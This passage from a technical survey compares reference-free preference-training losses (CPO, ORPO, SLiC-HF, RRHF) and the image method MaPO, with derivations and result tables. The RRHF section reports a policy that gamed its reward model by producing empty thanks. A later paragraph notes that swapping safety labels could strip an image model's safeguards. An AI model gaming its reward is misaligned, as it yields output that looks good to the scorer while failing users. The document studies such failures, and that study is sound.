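The likelihood margin is 2 whether the log-likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred outputs are −20 and −22 or −200 and −202. A loss that depends only on the margin can therefore fall while the preferred output becomes less likely, if the dispreferred output's log-likelihood falls faster. This is called likelihood displacement, and a later section covers it. Many reference-free losses guard against it with an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w | x), which pushes up the likelihood of the preferred output regardless of the dispreferred output's likelihood. MaPO, the image method in the next section, uses the same idea.

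### Five losses in one notation

Two of these losses are about as old as DPO. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used RRHF to train chatbots on several ranked answers per prompt, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used SLiC-HF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. CPO (Xu and colleagues), ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne) and a close relative of ORPO called ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) followed in 2024. In the table, s is the log-likelihood of a whole output, a is its average per token, and q = e^a is the typical token probability.

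| Loss | Preference term | SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | max(0, a_l − a_w) | −s_w |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − (s_w − s_l)) | −λ s_ref |
| CPO | −log σ(β(s_w − s_l)) | −s_w |
| ORPO | −λ log σ(log(q_w/(1 − q_w)) − log(q_l/(1 − q_l))) | −a_w |
| ASFT | −λ(log q_w + log(1 − q_l)) | −a_w |

RRHF sums its preference term over every pair of answers to a prompt and applies the SFT term to the best answer. In SLiC-HF, s_ref is the log-likelihood of a separate target text, which need not be y_w. In ORPO and ASFT, λ multiplies the preference term instead of the SFT term.

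The preference terms in CPO and ORPO are Bradley-Terry likelihoods. CPO's term is the reference-free loss derived earlier, with β log π as the score. ORPO's score is the logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q). *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score does not come from a reward-maximisation objective the way DPO's does.

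RRHF and SLiC-HF use hinge losses, which are zero once the gap between the outputs is large enough and rise linearly below that point. A hinge loss is not the negative logarithm of any choice probability. When two answers tie under RRHF, for example, the loss is zero whichever one the annotator preferred, so each would have to win with probability 1, which is impossible. ASFT treats y_w as an example of a good output and y_l as an example of a bad one. It has no term for the gap between them, so it isn't a Bradley-Terry likelihood either.

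The difference matters when annotators disagree. If 73% of them choose the same output, CPO's preference term is lowest where β times the margin is 1, the log-odds of the vote. SLiC-HF's is lowest at a margin of δ, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. RRHF's is lowest at an exact tie unless the vote is unanimous. This did no harm in the RRHF experiments, where a reward model scored all the answers and so the preferences never conflicted. When each pair has only one vote, a hinge loss has an advantage over the logistic loss because it stops widening the margin once it reaches a set value, after which only the SFT term acts on that pair.

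### The pull of an SFT term and the pull of a reference model

Xu and colleagues derive CPO's SFT term from a constraint on KL(π_w ‖ π), where π_w is the distribution of preferred outputs. Written out, this divergence is

E[log π_w(y | x)] − E[log π(y | x)]

with both averages over preferred outputs. Training cannot change the first average, and the second is the SFT term. The derivation doesn't give the term's weight, which CPO simply sets to 1.

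The penalty in RLHF is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own outputs and rises when the policy generates text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The SFT term averages over the preferred outputs in the dataset, rises when the policy assigns them low probability, and contains no information about the starting model.

Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for answers A, B and C, and annotators compare only A with B, choosing A 80% of the time. The SFT term is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. C falls to 0 because it is not in the data, even though it was the most likely answer at the start and no annotator rejected it. Under RLHF's KL penalty, C would keep some probability whatever its reward. The DPO and reference-free losses leave C's probability undetermined, as earlier sections showed, so the SFT term is what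 determines it.

CPO's SFT term also limits how far a small β can sharpen preferences. At β = 0.1, the reference-free loss alone is lowest when A is about a million times as likely as B. Adding the SFT term lowers the loss-minimising odds to about 4.75 to 1, close to the 4 to 1 split in the votes, because the preference term's gradient with respect to log π(y_w | x) has a magnitude of at most β, or 0.1, while the SFT term's is always 1.

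How well the likelihood term restrains a model depends on which texts it makes more likely. Zhao and colleagues say their term keeps the model close to its starting checkpoint, which is a fair description of their set-up because the targets were either the summaries used to fine-tune the checkpoint or the best of eight summaries the checkpoint wrote. The two choices gave almost the same result. A separate ranking model ranked the trained model's summaries above human-written ones 86.2% of the time with the fine-tuning summaries as targets and 85.5% with the checkpoint's own. They also report that a KL penalty had performed similarly in earlier work.

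Much of the improvement in that experiment came from the contrast between outputs. The starting model, with 770 million parameters, won 45.0% of comparisons with the human-written summaries. Further fine-tuning on the best of its own eight samples raised this to 65.4%, still about 20 points short of SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF also increased average length from 24 words to 38. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on people's comparisons of other models' summaries, length kept growing without levelling off, so the SFT term did not control it. Human raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% to 34%, but the two did about equally well at matched lengths.

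This restraint failed in one of the RRHF experiments. Yuan and colleagues normally sampled answers from the starting model, Alpaca 7B, before training began, and the result matched PPO in human comparisons, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses. When they instead sampled from the policy as it trained, its average reward rose from about −1 to 0.34, but its perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model) rose from about 14 to 64, and its answers became strings of friendly but empty thanks.

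The SFT term was present throughout, but its target was whichever answer the reward model scored highest. The policy now supplied most of the candidates, so the term reinforced the expressions of thanks. Yuan and colleagues then added a small KL penalty to the scores for diverging from the starting model. Perplexity fell to 20, and the reward of −0.86 was still better than PPO's. However, the penalty requires a reference model, which they had wanted to avoid.

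### CPO's translation experiment

Xu and colleagues developed CPO because they doubted the quality of the human translations that developers usually train on. Their starting model was ALMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter translator based on Llama 2. When they graded translations into English with KIWI-XXL, an automatic quality model that does not need a human translation for comparison, ALMA-13B beat the human version 73% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on human translations can teach a model to imitate them but not to avoid their mistakes.

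The preference data included 2,009 sentences in each of ten translation directions, to and from English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each sentence had three translations, from GPT-4, ALMA and a human. KIWI-XXL and a similar model, XCOMET, scored all three, and the highest-scoring translation became y_w and the lowest-scoring y_l. The data also included about 1,000 pairs with human labels. Training changed only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model. The table gives average scores on the 2021 and 2022 test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition.

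| System | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| Competition winners | 81.19 | 87.13 | 84.81 | 93.78 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 83.83 | 93.23 |
| ALMA-13B | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| ALMA-13B, SFT on y_w | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| ALMA-13B, DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
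| ALMA-13B, CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

For translation from English, SFT on the preferred translations and DPO each made ALMA slightly worse, while CPO raised its KIWI-XXL score by 3.1 points. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues trained with each of CPO's two terms alone, and both versions did worse than full CPO. The DPO in the table has no SFT term. Adding one closes most of the gap with CPO in both translation directions, as an earlier section reported, so CPO's lead over DPO comes mainly from the SFT term and not from the missing reference model.

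The same automatic models chose the training pairs and graded the results, which could have inflated the scores. Xu and colleagues checked this by building the preference data with only one grader, and the scores from the other improved almost as much. They also had four bilingual speakers rate 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 with ALMA to 5.16 with CPO. CPO's version was rated higher in 37.5% of cases and ALMA's in 22.2%, and the rest were ties.

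CPO worked best when the rejected translations were good. Replacing them with copies of y_w in which a program had deleted and swapped words lowered the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English, from 85.74 to 83.13. A model as good as ALMA presumably gains little from learning to avoid such errors.

The recipe did less well in chat, where lengths vary more. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct with CPO, and its AlpacaEval 2 answers were nearly 50% longer than SimPO's. CPO's raw win rate was 28.8%, but its length-controlled rate was 23.8%. CPO uses summed log-likelihoods, which tend to make answers longer, and its SFT term does not appear to prevent this.

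### Odds and probabilities in ORPO

ORPO compares odds instead of probabilities. Hong and colleagues interpret the odds q/(1 − q) as how many times more likely the model is to generate an output than not to generate it. But q is the typical probability of one token, and their interpretation would be right if q were the probability of the whole output. A 200-token answer with q = 0.8 has a probability π(y | x) of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so 1 − π(y | x) is practically 1 and the odds of the whole answer practically equal its probability. ORPO's odds therefore differ from probabilities only because of length normalisation. Without it, the preference term would be the plain reference-free loss with β = 1.

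With normalisation, the logarithm of the odds ratio is

log(q_w/q_l) + log((1 − q_l)/(1 − q_w))

The second part adds to the first whenever the two outputs differ. If q_w is 0.8 and q_l is 0.2, the probability ratio is 4, but the odds are 4 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 16. The odds also respond more strongly at high probabilities. The slope of log(q/(1 − q)) with respect to log q is 1/(1 − q), which is 1.25 at q = 0.2 and 5 at q = 0.8. (Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, which is the wrong way round.)

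The table compares ORPO's preference term (λ = 1) with the same loss applied to the probability ratio. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the average log-probabilities.

| q_w, q_l | Ratio | Loss | Upward push on y_w | Downward push on y_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | Probability, 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Odds, 16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | Probability, 1/4 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
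| 0.2, 0.8 | Odds, 1/16 | 2.83 | 1.18 | 4.71 |

The odds version pushes hardest on whichever output is more probable. On the misranked pair, it lowers y_l four times as hard as it raises y_w. In practice the SFT term outweighs this imbalance. It adds an upward push of 1 on y_w, while the odds term is scaled by λ, which Hong and colleagues set to 0.1 for Mistral 7B. The total push is then 1.12 upwards on y_w and 0.47 downwards on y_l.

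The ORPO paper argues for odds because the probability ratio forces too extreme a contrast on a model that is still learning the task. With q_w at 0.8, the probability ratio at β = 1 gives a loss of 0.06 only when q_l falls to 0.05, while the odds ratio gives the same loss when q_l is 0.2. But the paper compares the odds ratio with probability ratios scaled by β = 0.2 and β = 1. At β = 2, the probability ratio also gives a loss of 0.06 when q_l is 0.2. For this pair, then, a developer can get the milder contrast by raising β, without using odds.

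### One stage or two

Hong and colleagues proposed merging supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training into one stage by running ORPO directly on a pretrained model. The SFT term trains the model on the task, and the preference term trains it to avoid the rejected answers. They had noticed that fine-tuning a small model on preferred answers alone also raised the likelihood of the rejected ones, often to a similar level. With ORPO, the likelihood of the preferred answers rose about as much as it had with fine-tuning alone, while that of the rejected ones fell. ORPO also needs only two forward passes for each pair, while DPO needs four.

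ORPO's best-known result is a score of 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, against 11.0% for Zephyr β, a version of the same model trained with SFT and then DPO. Each score is uncertain by about a point, so the two are effectively equal, but ORPO used one fewer training stage. The ORPO paper also reports its own DPO runs. On Llama 2 7B, DPO produced text too broken to evaluate, which suggests a failed run more than a weakness of DPO. On smaller models, with a reward model as judge, ORPO's win rate over DPO on a dialogue dataset was 41.7% at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion.

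Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the merger directly by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with ORPO and ASFT, both in their original one-stage form and as a second stage after SFT. They tuned each version separately and allowed the one-stage runs up to two epochs to give them a similar training budget. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| First stage | Second stage | SFT term in the final stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
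|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | – | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO | None | Yes | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ASFT | None | Yes | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO | Yes | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ASFT | Yes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO | No | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT | ASFT | No | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | No | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO, which merges SFT and preference optimisation into one stage, does much better than SFT alone but scores about 9 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than two separate stages. A separate SFT stage helped only when the second stage had no SFT term. Meng and colleagues also got better results from ORPO when they started from a fine-tuned checkpoint.

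Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected that the SFT term was redundant because the preference terms already contain −log q_w. For ASFT this is plain from the formula. For ORPO they use the identity

ORPO's term = −log q_w − log(1 − q_l) + log(q_w(1 − q_l) + q_l(1 − q_w))

The last part removes the protection, however. ORPO's preference term is 0.06 when q_w is 0.8 and q_l is 0.2, and it is still 0.06 when q_w falls to 0.2 and q_l to about 0.015. ASFT's rises from 0.45 to 1.62 over the same change. ORPO's preference term does not stop the preferred output's likelihood from falling, so its success without an SFT term must come from something else, such as the good starting point and the much lower learning rate of the second stage.

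Training in a single stage also saves less than it seems to. When Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score with about a tenth of the dataset, or some 20,000 conversations. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO (another loss that uses a reference model) did better than the other methods.

### The role of β and of pairwise comparison

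ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies the log-odds, so β = 1 gives the original loss. While λ rescales the whole preference term, a smaller β makes the weight on a pair fade more slowly as the gap grows. Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3 on the 8-billion-parameter model. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points.

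The best β values for ORPO were between 0.2 and 0.7. At β = 0.5, an odds ratio of 16 counts as much as a probability ratio of 4 at β = 1. Hong and colleagues chose the odds because they give a milder contrast, but for the pair in the earlier example, tuning β cancels that effect.

The study compared eight losses, all with SFT and β. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between the scores of the two outputs. ASFT and three losses that use a reference model are pointwise, and push each score up or down separately. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on all three chat measures. The pairwise losses had an equally clear advantage on Llama 3.1 8B, but results on a 3-billion-parameter Llama were mixed. In summarisation, nearly all the methods won over 90% of comparisons. Neither using odds nor using a reference model made a consistent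 difference.

Their proposed explanation is that training with a pointwise loss goes partly into shifting all the scores for a prompt together, which does not change the ranking, while a pairwise loss is unaffected by such shifts. Four losses of each kind is also a small sample, since the losses differ in other ways. ORPO and ASFT make the cleanest comparison because they use the same score, and ORPO, the pairwise loss, reached 24.1 against 16.4 for ASFT. An SFT term is also pointwise, which may partly explain why it hurt performance in the second stage.

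### Chat quality against arithmetic

Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using preference labels from ArmoRM. The table shows how this affected scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, alongside results for models trained on the same data with other losses. KTO is a loss that uses a reference model and outputs rated individually.

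| Method | SFT term | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | No | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| SimPO | Yes | 64.1 | 41.4 |
| DPO | No | 54.5 | 48.2 |
| RRHF | Yes | 58.7 | 37.9 |
| ORPO | Yes | 66.7 | 38.1 |
| CPO | Yes | 67.8 | 34.1 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 68.2 | 33.9 |
| KTO | No | 66.4 | 34.1 |

The SFT term recovered 8.4 of the 13 points that SimPO had lost in arithmetic, but lowered its chat score by 12.3 points. Meng and colleagues observe that losses with an SFT term generally kept their mathematical ability. But KTO kept it without an SFT term, and RRHF lost 10 points despite having one. Across the table, the models that improved least in chat mostly lost least in arithmetic, so the SFT term may help largely by weakening preference training overall.

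A lower learning rate has a similar effect. In another test of the same model, with a different protocol for the mathematics problems, halving SimPO's learning rate lowered its chat score from 53.7% to 44.6% but raised its arithmetic score from 57.4% to 77.0%, close to the starting model's 78.5%. As far as the two protocols can be compared, this is a better trade-off than adding the SFT term. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO without an SFT term raised the chat score from 51.1% to 72.4% without lowering the arithmetic score, which was 87.4% before training and 88.0% after.

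## MaPO: likelihood margins for image models

Margin-aware Preference Optimization (MaPO) applies the CPO recipe, a reference-free preference loss plus an SFT term, to text-to-image models. Hong and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and published a revised version in 2026. Unlike with text models, nobody can compute the exact likelihood of an image model's finished output, so MaPO and competing methods use the model's error in removing noise from the image instead.

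### Denoising error in place of likelihood

A diffusion model learns from images to which a program has added random noise. For a clean image x₀, training picks a timestep t between 1 and T, with T usually 1,000, and forms

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

where ε is Gaussian noise. As t grows, α_t shrinks and σ_t rises, so x_t ranges from almost clean to almost pure noise. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt c, and predicts ε. Its denoising error D is the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise, averaged over all the numbers that encode the image and over random choices of t and ε. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

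A text's tokens include every choice the model made in writing it, but a finished image does not show which sequence of noisy images led to it, so its exact likelihood is an integral over all possible sequences. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) calls even the likelihood of one full sequence intractable to compute directly. Each sequence has hundreds of steps, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that DPO would need the density of every step for two images under two models.

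There is, however, a computable upper bound on the negative log-likelihood:

−log π(x₀ | c) ≤ T · E[w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²] + C

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, w_t is a weight for each timestep, and C does not depend on the network. The squared error appears because each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution, whose log-density falls with the squared distance from its mean. Reducing the error lowers the bound, so −D can replace log π(y | x) in a preference loss.

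The substitution is approximate. The bound may be tighter for one image than for another, so the image with the lower error may not be the more likely one. Practitioners also usually set all the weights w_t equal, which makes slightly noisy images count less than they do in the true bound.

Images avoid the length problem because training resizes them all to the same dimensions, but visual complexity causes a similar problem. A clear sky is easier to denoise than a crowd, so D is lower for the sky whichever picture people prefer.

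### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first version of DPO for diffusion models. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarises its derivation, which starts from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty but measures the penalty on whole denoising sequences instead of finished images. The same algebra as in DPO then gives a loss of the form −log σ(E[…]), where the average is over all the denoising sequences that could have led to each image.

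Two approximations make this loss usable. Because −log σ is convex, moving the average outside it can only raise the loss, so training can draw one random timestep per pair and minimise an upper bound. The sequences should also come from the trained model's own denoising process, which is impractical to sample for a given finished image. As the derivation in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) shows, the method simply adds noise to the image instead. The ratio of two Gaussian densities then reduces to a difference of squared errors, and the result is

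Diffusion-DPO loss = −log σ(β((D_l − D_w) − (R_l − R_w)))

where D_w and D_l are the trained model's errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, and R_w and R_l are the reference model's. The constant β has absorbed T and the timestep weights, so its values run into the thousands. This is the DPO loss with D_l − D_w in place of the likelihood margin. Every pair again starts at a difference of 0, and the reference terms cancel whatever advantage a clear sky has over a crowd.

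### The MaPO loss

The 2024 version of MaPO halves the error, L = D/2, and turns it into a score:

φ(L) = L/(e^L − 1)

The score is 1 for an error of zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The full loss is

margin loss = −log σ(T(φ(L_w) − φ(L_l)))

MaPO loss = D_w + β · margin loss

with T = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The first term, D_w, is the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image, and does the job of an SFT term. The margin loss is a Bradley-Terry likelihood in which each image has the reward Tφ(L).

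In the revised paper, Hong and colleagues defend this reward by arguing that the Bradley-Terry model works with any score that ranks outputs properly, and that DPO's log-ratio is one option. This argument justifies fitting preferences with φ, but it does not identify an objective that the trained policy maximises, whereas the derivations of DPO and of the plain reference-free loss do.

In practice φ is close to a log-likelihood score anyway. For small errors,

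φ(L) = 1 − L/2 + L²/12 − …

so T(φ(L_w) − φ(L_l)) is approximately 250(D_l − D_w). Up to a small curvature, the margin loss is therefore Diffusion-DPO without its reference terms and with a fixed β of 250.

The table shows how the loss acts on four pairs. The weight is σ(T(φ(L_l) − φ(L_w))), and the last two columns show how strongly the whole loss, including the SFT term, pushes each error down or up.

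| D_w | D_l | φ(L_w) | φ(L_l) | T × difference | Weight | Push on D_w | Push on D_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.9752 | 0.9508 | 24.4 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 down | 0 |
| 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.9752 | 0.9747 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 5.7 down | 4.7 up |
| 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.9747 | 0.9752 | −0.49 | 0.62 | 8.6 down | 7.6 up |
| 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.9508 | 0.9752 | −24.4 | 1.00 | 13.1 down | 12.3 up |

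The scores in the first row are 0.975 and 0.951, and multiplying their small difference by 1,000 gives a near-certain preference. The margin loss is therefore saturated, and only the SFT term still acts on the pair. In the second row, the errors differ by 2%, the predicted preference is 62%, and most of the update comes from the margin loss. The two terms affect the preferred image equally when D_l exceeds D_w by about 0.01, and at larger gaps MaPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning.

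An error gap of 0.01 can easily come from the content of the two pictures. If annotators prefer the crowd to the sky, MaPO starts with the pair badly misranked and keeps a high weight on it until the model denoises the crowd about as well as the sky. If they prefer the sky, the margin loss may give the pair almost no weight from the first step. Diffusion-DPO would start with a weight of 1/2 in either case. MaPO has no correction for image complexity comparable to SimPO's length normalisation.

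Timesteps cause a further imbalance, because the error is high when an image contains little noise, which is hard to pick out, and close to zero when the image is almost all noise. MaPO makes the comparison within a pair fair by giving both images the same timestep and the same noise, but it multiplies the score gap by the same factor of 1,000 at every timestep. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) treats unequal reward scales across timesteps as a general problem in preference training for diffusion models, and proposes a timestep-aware training strategy to reduce it.

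### Checking the gradient

The strength of MaPO's push on an image depends on the slope of φ. The quotient rule gives

−φ′(L) = (L·e^L − e^L + 1)/(e^L − 1)²

The 2024 paper prints a different expression, (e^L − L − 1)/(e^L − 1)². It appears to have dropped a factor of e^L from the term L·e^L, which also changed the sign. Both expressions equal 1/2 at L = 0 and decrease towards 0, so the paper describes their general shape correctly. At L = 0.05, however, the correct slope is 0.492 and the printed formula gives 0.484. At L = 1, they are 0.339 and 0.243. The printed gradient of the margin loss also has a minus sign that would make training raise the preferred image's error. These errors did not affect the experiments, because the software differentiates the loss automatically.

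Hong and colleagues conclude from the shape of the slope that, as the preferred image's error falls, its gradient should become stronger relative to the dispreferred image's. The effect exists but is tiny at realistic errors. With D_w = 0.10 and D_l = 0.20, the preferred image's slope is less than 2% larger than the dispreferred image's.

### A different balance in the 2026 version

The revised paper drops the factor T and the halving, raises the score to the power β, and divides the margin loss by β:

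MaPO loss (2026) = D_w − (1/β) log σ(φ(D_w)^β − φ(D_l)^β)

Hong and colleagues want a bounded score because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, so a model can keep lowering its loss by driving the rewards of the two images apart. The 2024 version also used bounded scores, but it multiplied them by 1,000, so the bound had no practical effect because the logistic function flattens out long before a difference of 1,000.

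The new formula has a much tighter limit. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the predicted chance that one image wins stays between 27% and 73%. The model therefore cannot represent 90% agreement among annotators. The weight on a pair also never falls below 0.27, so the margin loss no longer switches off for well-ranked pairs.

However, the margin loss is now weaker than the SFT term for any β of at least 1. Its gradient with respect to either image's error is at most 0.37 in magnitude, while the SFT term's gradient with respect to the preferred image's error is 1. In the 2024 version, the margin loss had about five times the gradient of the SFT term on a close pair. Results from the two versions therefore come from slightly different methods.

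### Style and safety experiments in 2024

Hong and colleagues built two datasets with deliberate reference mismatch. They used GPT-3.5 to remove style words from prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2, a large public collection of people's choices between generated images. For Pick-Style, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an openly available image model, then generated two images of each scene. The preferred image came from the prompt with a cartoon or pixel-art style phrase added at the front, and the dispreferred one came from the plain prompt. Pick-Safety reverses the mismatch, with ordinary images preferred and sexual images dispreferred.

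They trained SDXL on 1,000 pairs of each kind with MaPO, with Diffusion-DPO, and with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images alone. At 64 pairs per update and 2,000 updates, training passed over each dataset about 128 times. GPT-4o then compared images from the trained models. The style test used 100 new prompts.

GPT-4o chose MaPO's image over those of the other two trained models almost every time for pixel art and in more than 73% of cases for cartoons. MaPO also beat the untrained SDXL with the style written into the prompt, by 66% on one style and 83% on the other. In the safety test, which used a published set of prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, MaPO won 92% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and 87% with Diffusion-DPO.

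These large differences fit the argument that reference targets slow DPO down when the preferred images are unlikely under the reference model. But MaPO also has an SFT term, which Diffusion-DPO lacks. Supervised fine-tuning alone beat Diffusion-DPO on cartoons, so this term probably accounts for part of MaPO's lead, as it did for CPO's in translation. The 2024 ablations for MaPO vary only β and the learning rate, so they do not test Diffusion-DPO with an SFT term.

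GPT-4o also judged a narrow question. For cartoons, its instructions asked which image followed the prompt better and looked more like a cartoon. One test prompt asked for a spaceship battle with "cinematic composition", and the MaPO-trained model produced a cartoon. Hong and colleagues count this as success because the model had learned the preferred style, but a user who wanted a cinematic picture would consider it a failure. The safety instructions can conflict in a similar way, because an image cannot both follow a request for nudity and be safe for all audiences.

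The mismatch is artificial because SDXL generated the preferred cartoons. It could already produce the style when prompted for it, so training mainly taught it to do so without the style phrase. This is easier than learning a style the model has never produced.

Hong and colleagues warn that a method that needs only 1,000 pairs and no reference model also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards and have it generate unsafe images. Someone would only have to swap the labels in a dataset like Pick-Safety.

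### General preferences and cost

MaPO has almost no advantage on ordinary preference data, where the mismatch is mild. Hong and colleagues trained SDXL on about a million pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and scored images for 500 test prompts with three automatic models. HPS v2.1 and PickScore predict which image people would choose for a prompt, and the Aesthetics score rates appearance regardless of the prompt.

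| Model | Aesthetics | HPS v2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.03 | 30.0 | 22.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.95 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 31.1 | 22.7 |
| MaPO | 6.17 | 31.2 | 22.5 |

MaPO and Diffusion-DPO score almost the same on HPS, and each leads on one of the other two metrics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered SDXL's scores on all three, so the margin loss must be responsible for MaPO's improvement over the original SDXL here.

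People also compared MaPO with other models on Imgsys, a website where anonymous visitors choose between images from two unnamed models. In June 2024, MaPO ranked 7th of 25 models, while SDXL ranked 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th. The ranking used about 4,000 votes, which is few for 25 models, and it placed Diffusion-DPO below SDXL, the model it was meant to improve. It is still some evidence for MaPO, because the voters had no connection to the training data or the automatic scores.

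MaPO needed moderately less time and memory than Diffusion-DPO. On four A100 GPUs with the same batch size, training took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less peak memory, not counting the model itself. Removing Diffusion-DPO's reference model cannot come close to halving the training time, because that model only makes predictions and skips the gradient computation, which takes more compute. The largest batch that fitted on one GPU also rose from 4 pairs to 16, which matters more than these savings to developers with little hardware.

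Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, measured smaller savings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller model. MaPO took 162 seconds per update, 11.5% less than Diffusion-DPO's 183, and its peak memory was 53.8 GB, 5.6% less than Diffusion-DPO's 57.0 GB.

### Five tasks in the revised paper

For the 2026 version, Hong and colleagues replaced the small datasets with larger ones and added tasks. They sampled 20,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, generated images with a newer model, FLUX.1-Schnell, and had two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, grade the images. The new datasets cover safety, cartoon style and the depiction of different cultures. Two more tasks are general preference and personalisation, in which the model learns to draw a specific object from a few photographs.

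The MaPO paper also measured the mismatch in each task by using DINOv2, an image-representation network, to compare the model's own images with the dataset's. From smallest to largest mismatch, the tasks were general preference, culture, safety, style and personalisation. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO also widened from culture to safety to style. In the safety task, supervised fine-tuning got worse as the dataset grew, while MaPO kept improving.

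This is better evidence for the role of reference mismatch than the 2024 experiments, because the size of the mismatch is now measured. But there are only three tasks, and they differ in more than mismatch. The new images also come from FLUX, while the model being trained is SDXL, so the SFT term teaches SDXL to imitate FLUX, a benefit that plain Diffusion-DPO lacks.

Personalisation needs no annotators, because the photographs serve as the preferred images and the model's own attempts at the same prompt as the dispreferred ones. Any set of target images can become preference data this way. Hong and colleagues report that MaPO matches or beats methods designed for a single task, and their abstract lists DreamBooth, a well-known personalisation method, among those it outperforms.

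### What other groups found

MaPO soon became a standard baseline for new methods, which provides some independent tests. Li and colleagues compared released SDXL checkpoints with their own method, DMPO, which keeps the reference model but reverses the KL divergence that Diffusion-DPO implicitly minimises. Fu and colleagues also tested MaPO on SDXL, and said they used official checkpoints where these existed. The table gives both groups' results on HPS v2 benchmark prompts. The PickScore, HPS and CLIP values are multiplied by 100. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and ImageReward is another model of human choices.

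| Tested by | Model | PickScore | HPS | CLIP | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SDXL | 22.71 | 27.30 | 37.75 | 6.11 | 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues | Diffusion-DPO | 23.14 | 27.77 | 38.90 | 6.15 | 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues | MaPO | 22.79 | 27.65 | 38.01 | 6.21 | 0.78 |
| Fu and colleagues | SDXL | 22.90 | 29.00 | 38.47 | 6.13 | 0.90 |
| Fu and colleagues | Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 29.27 | 38.40 | 6.14 | 1.02 |
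| Fu and colleagues | MaPO | 22.93 | 29.34 | 38.40 | 6.19 | 0.97 |

In the first group's tests, Diffusion-DPO beats MaPO on every measure except aesthetics, and Li and colleagues found the same pattern on two other sets of prompts. In the second group's tests, MaPO is slightly ahead on PickScore and HPS as well. Both groups used 50 denoising steps and the same guidance scale (how strongly the prompt steers the image), so the discrepancy probably comes from details such as random seeds, resolution or the version of the scoring software. The HPS score of untrained SDXL differs by 1.7 points between the papers, several times the difference between any two methods within either paper.

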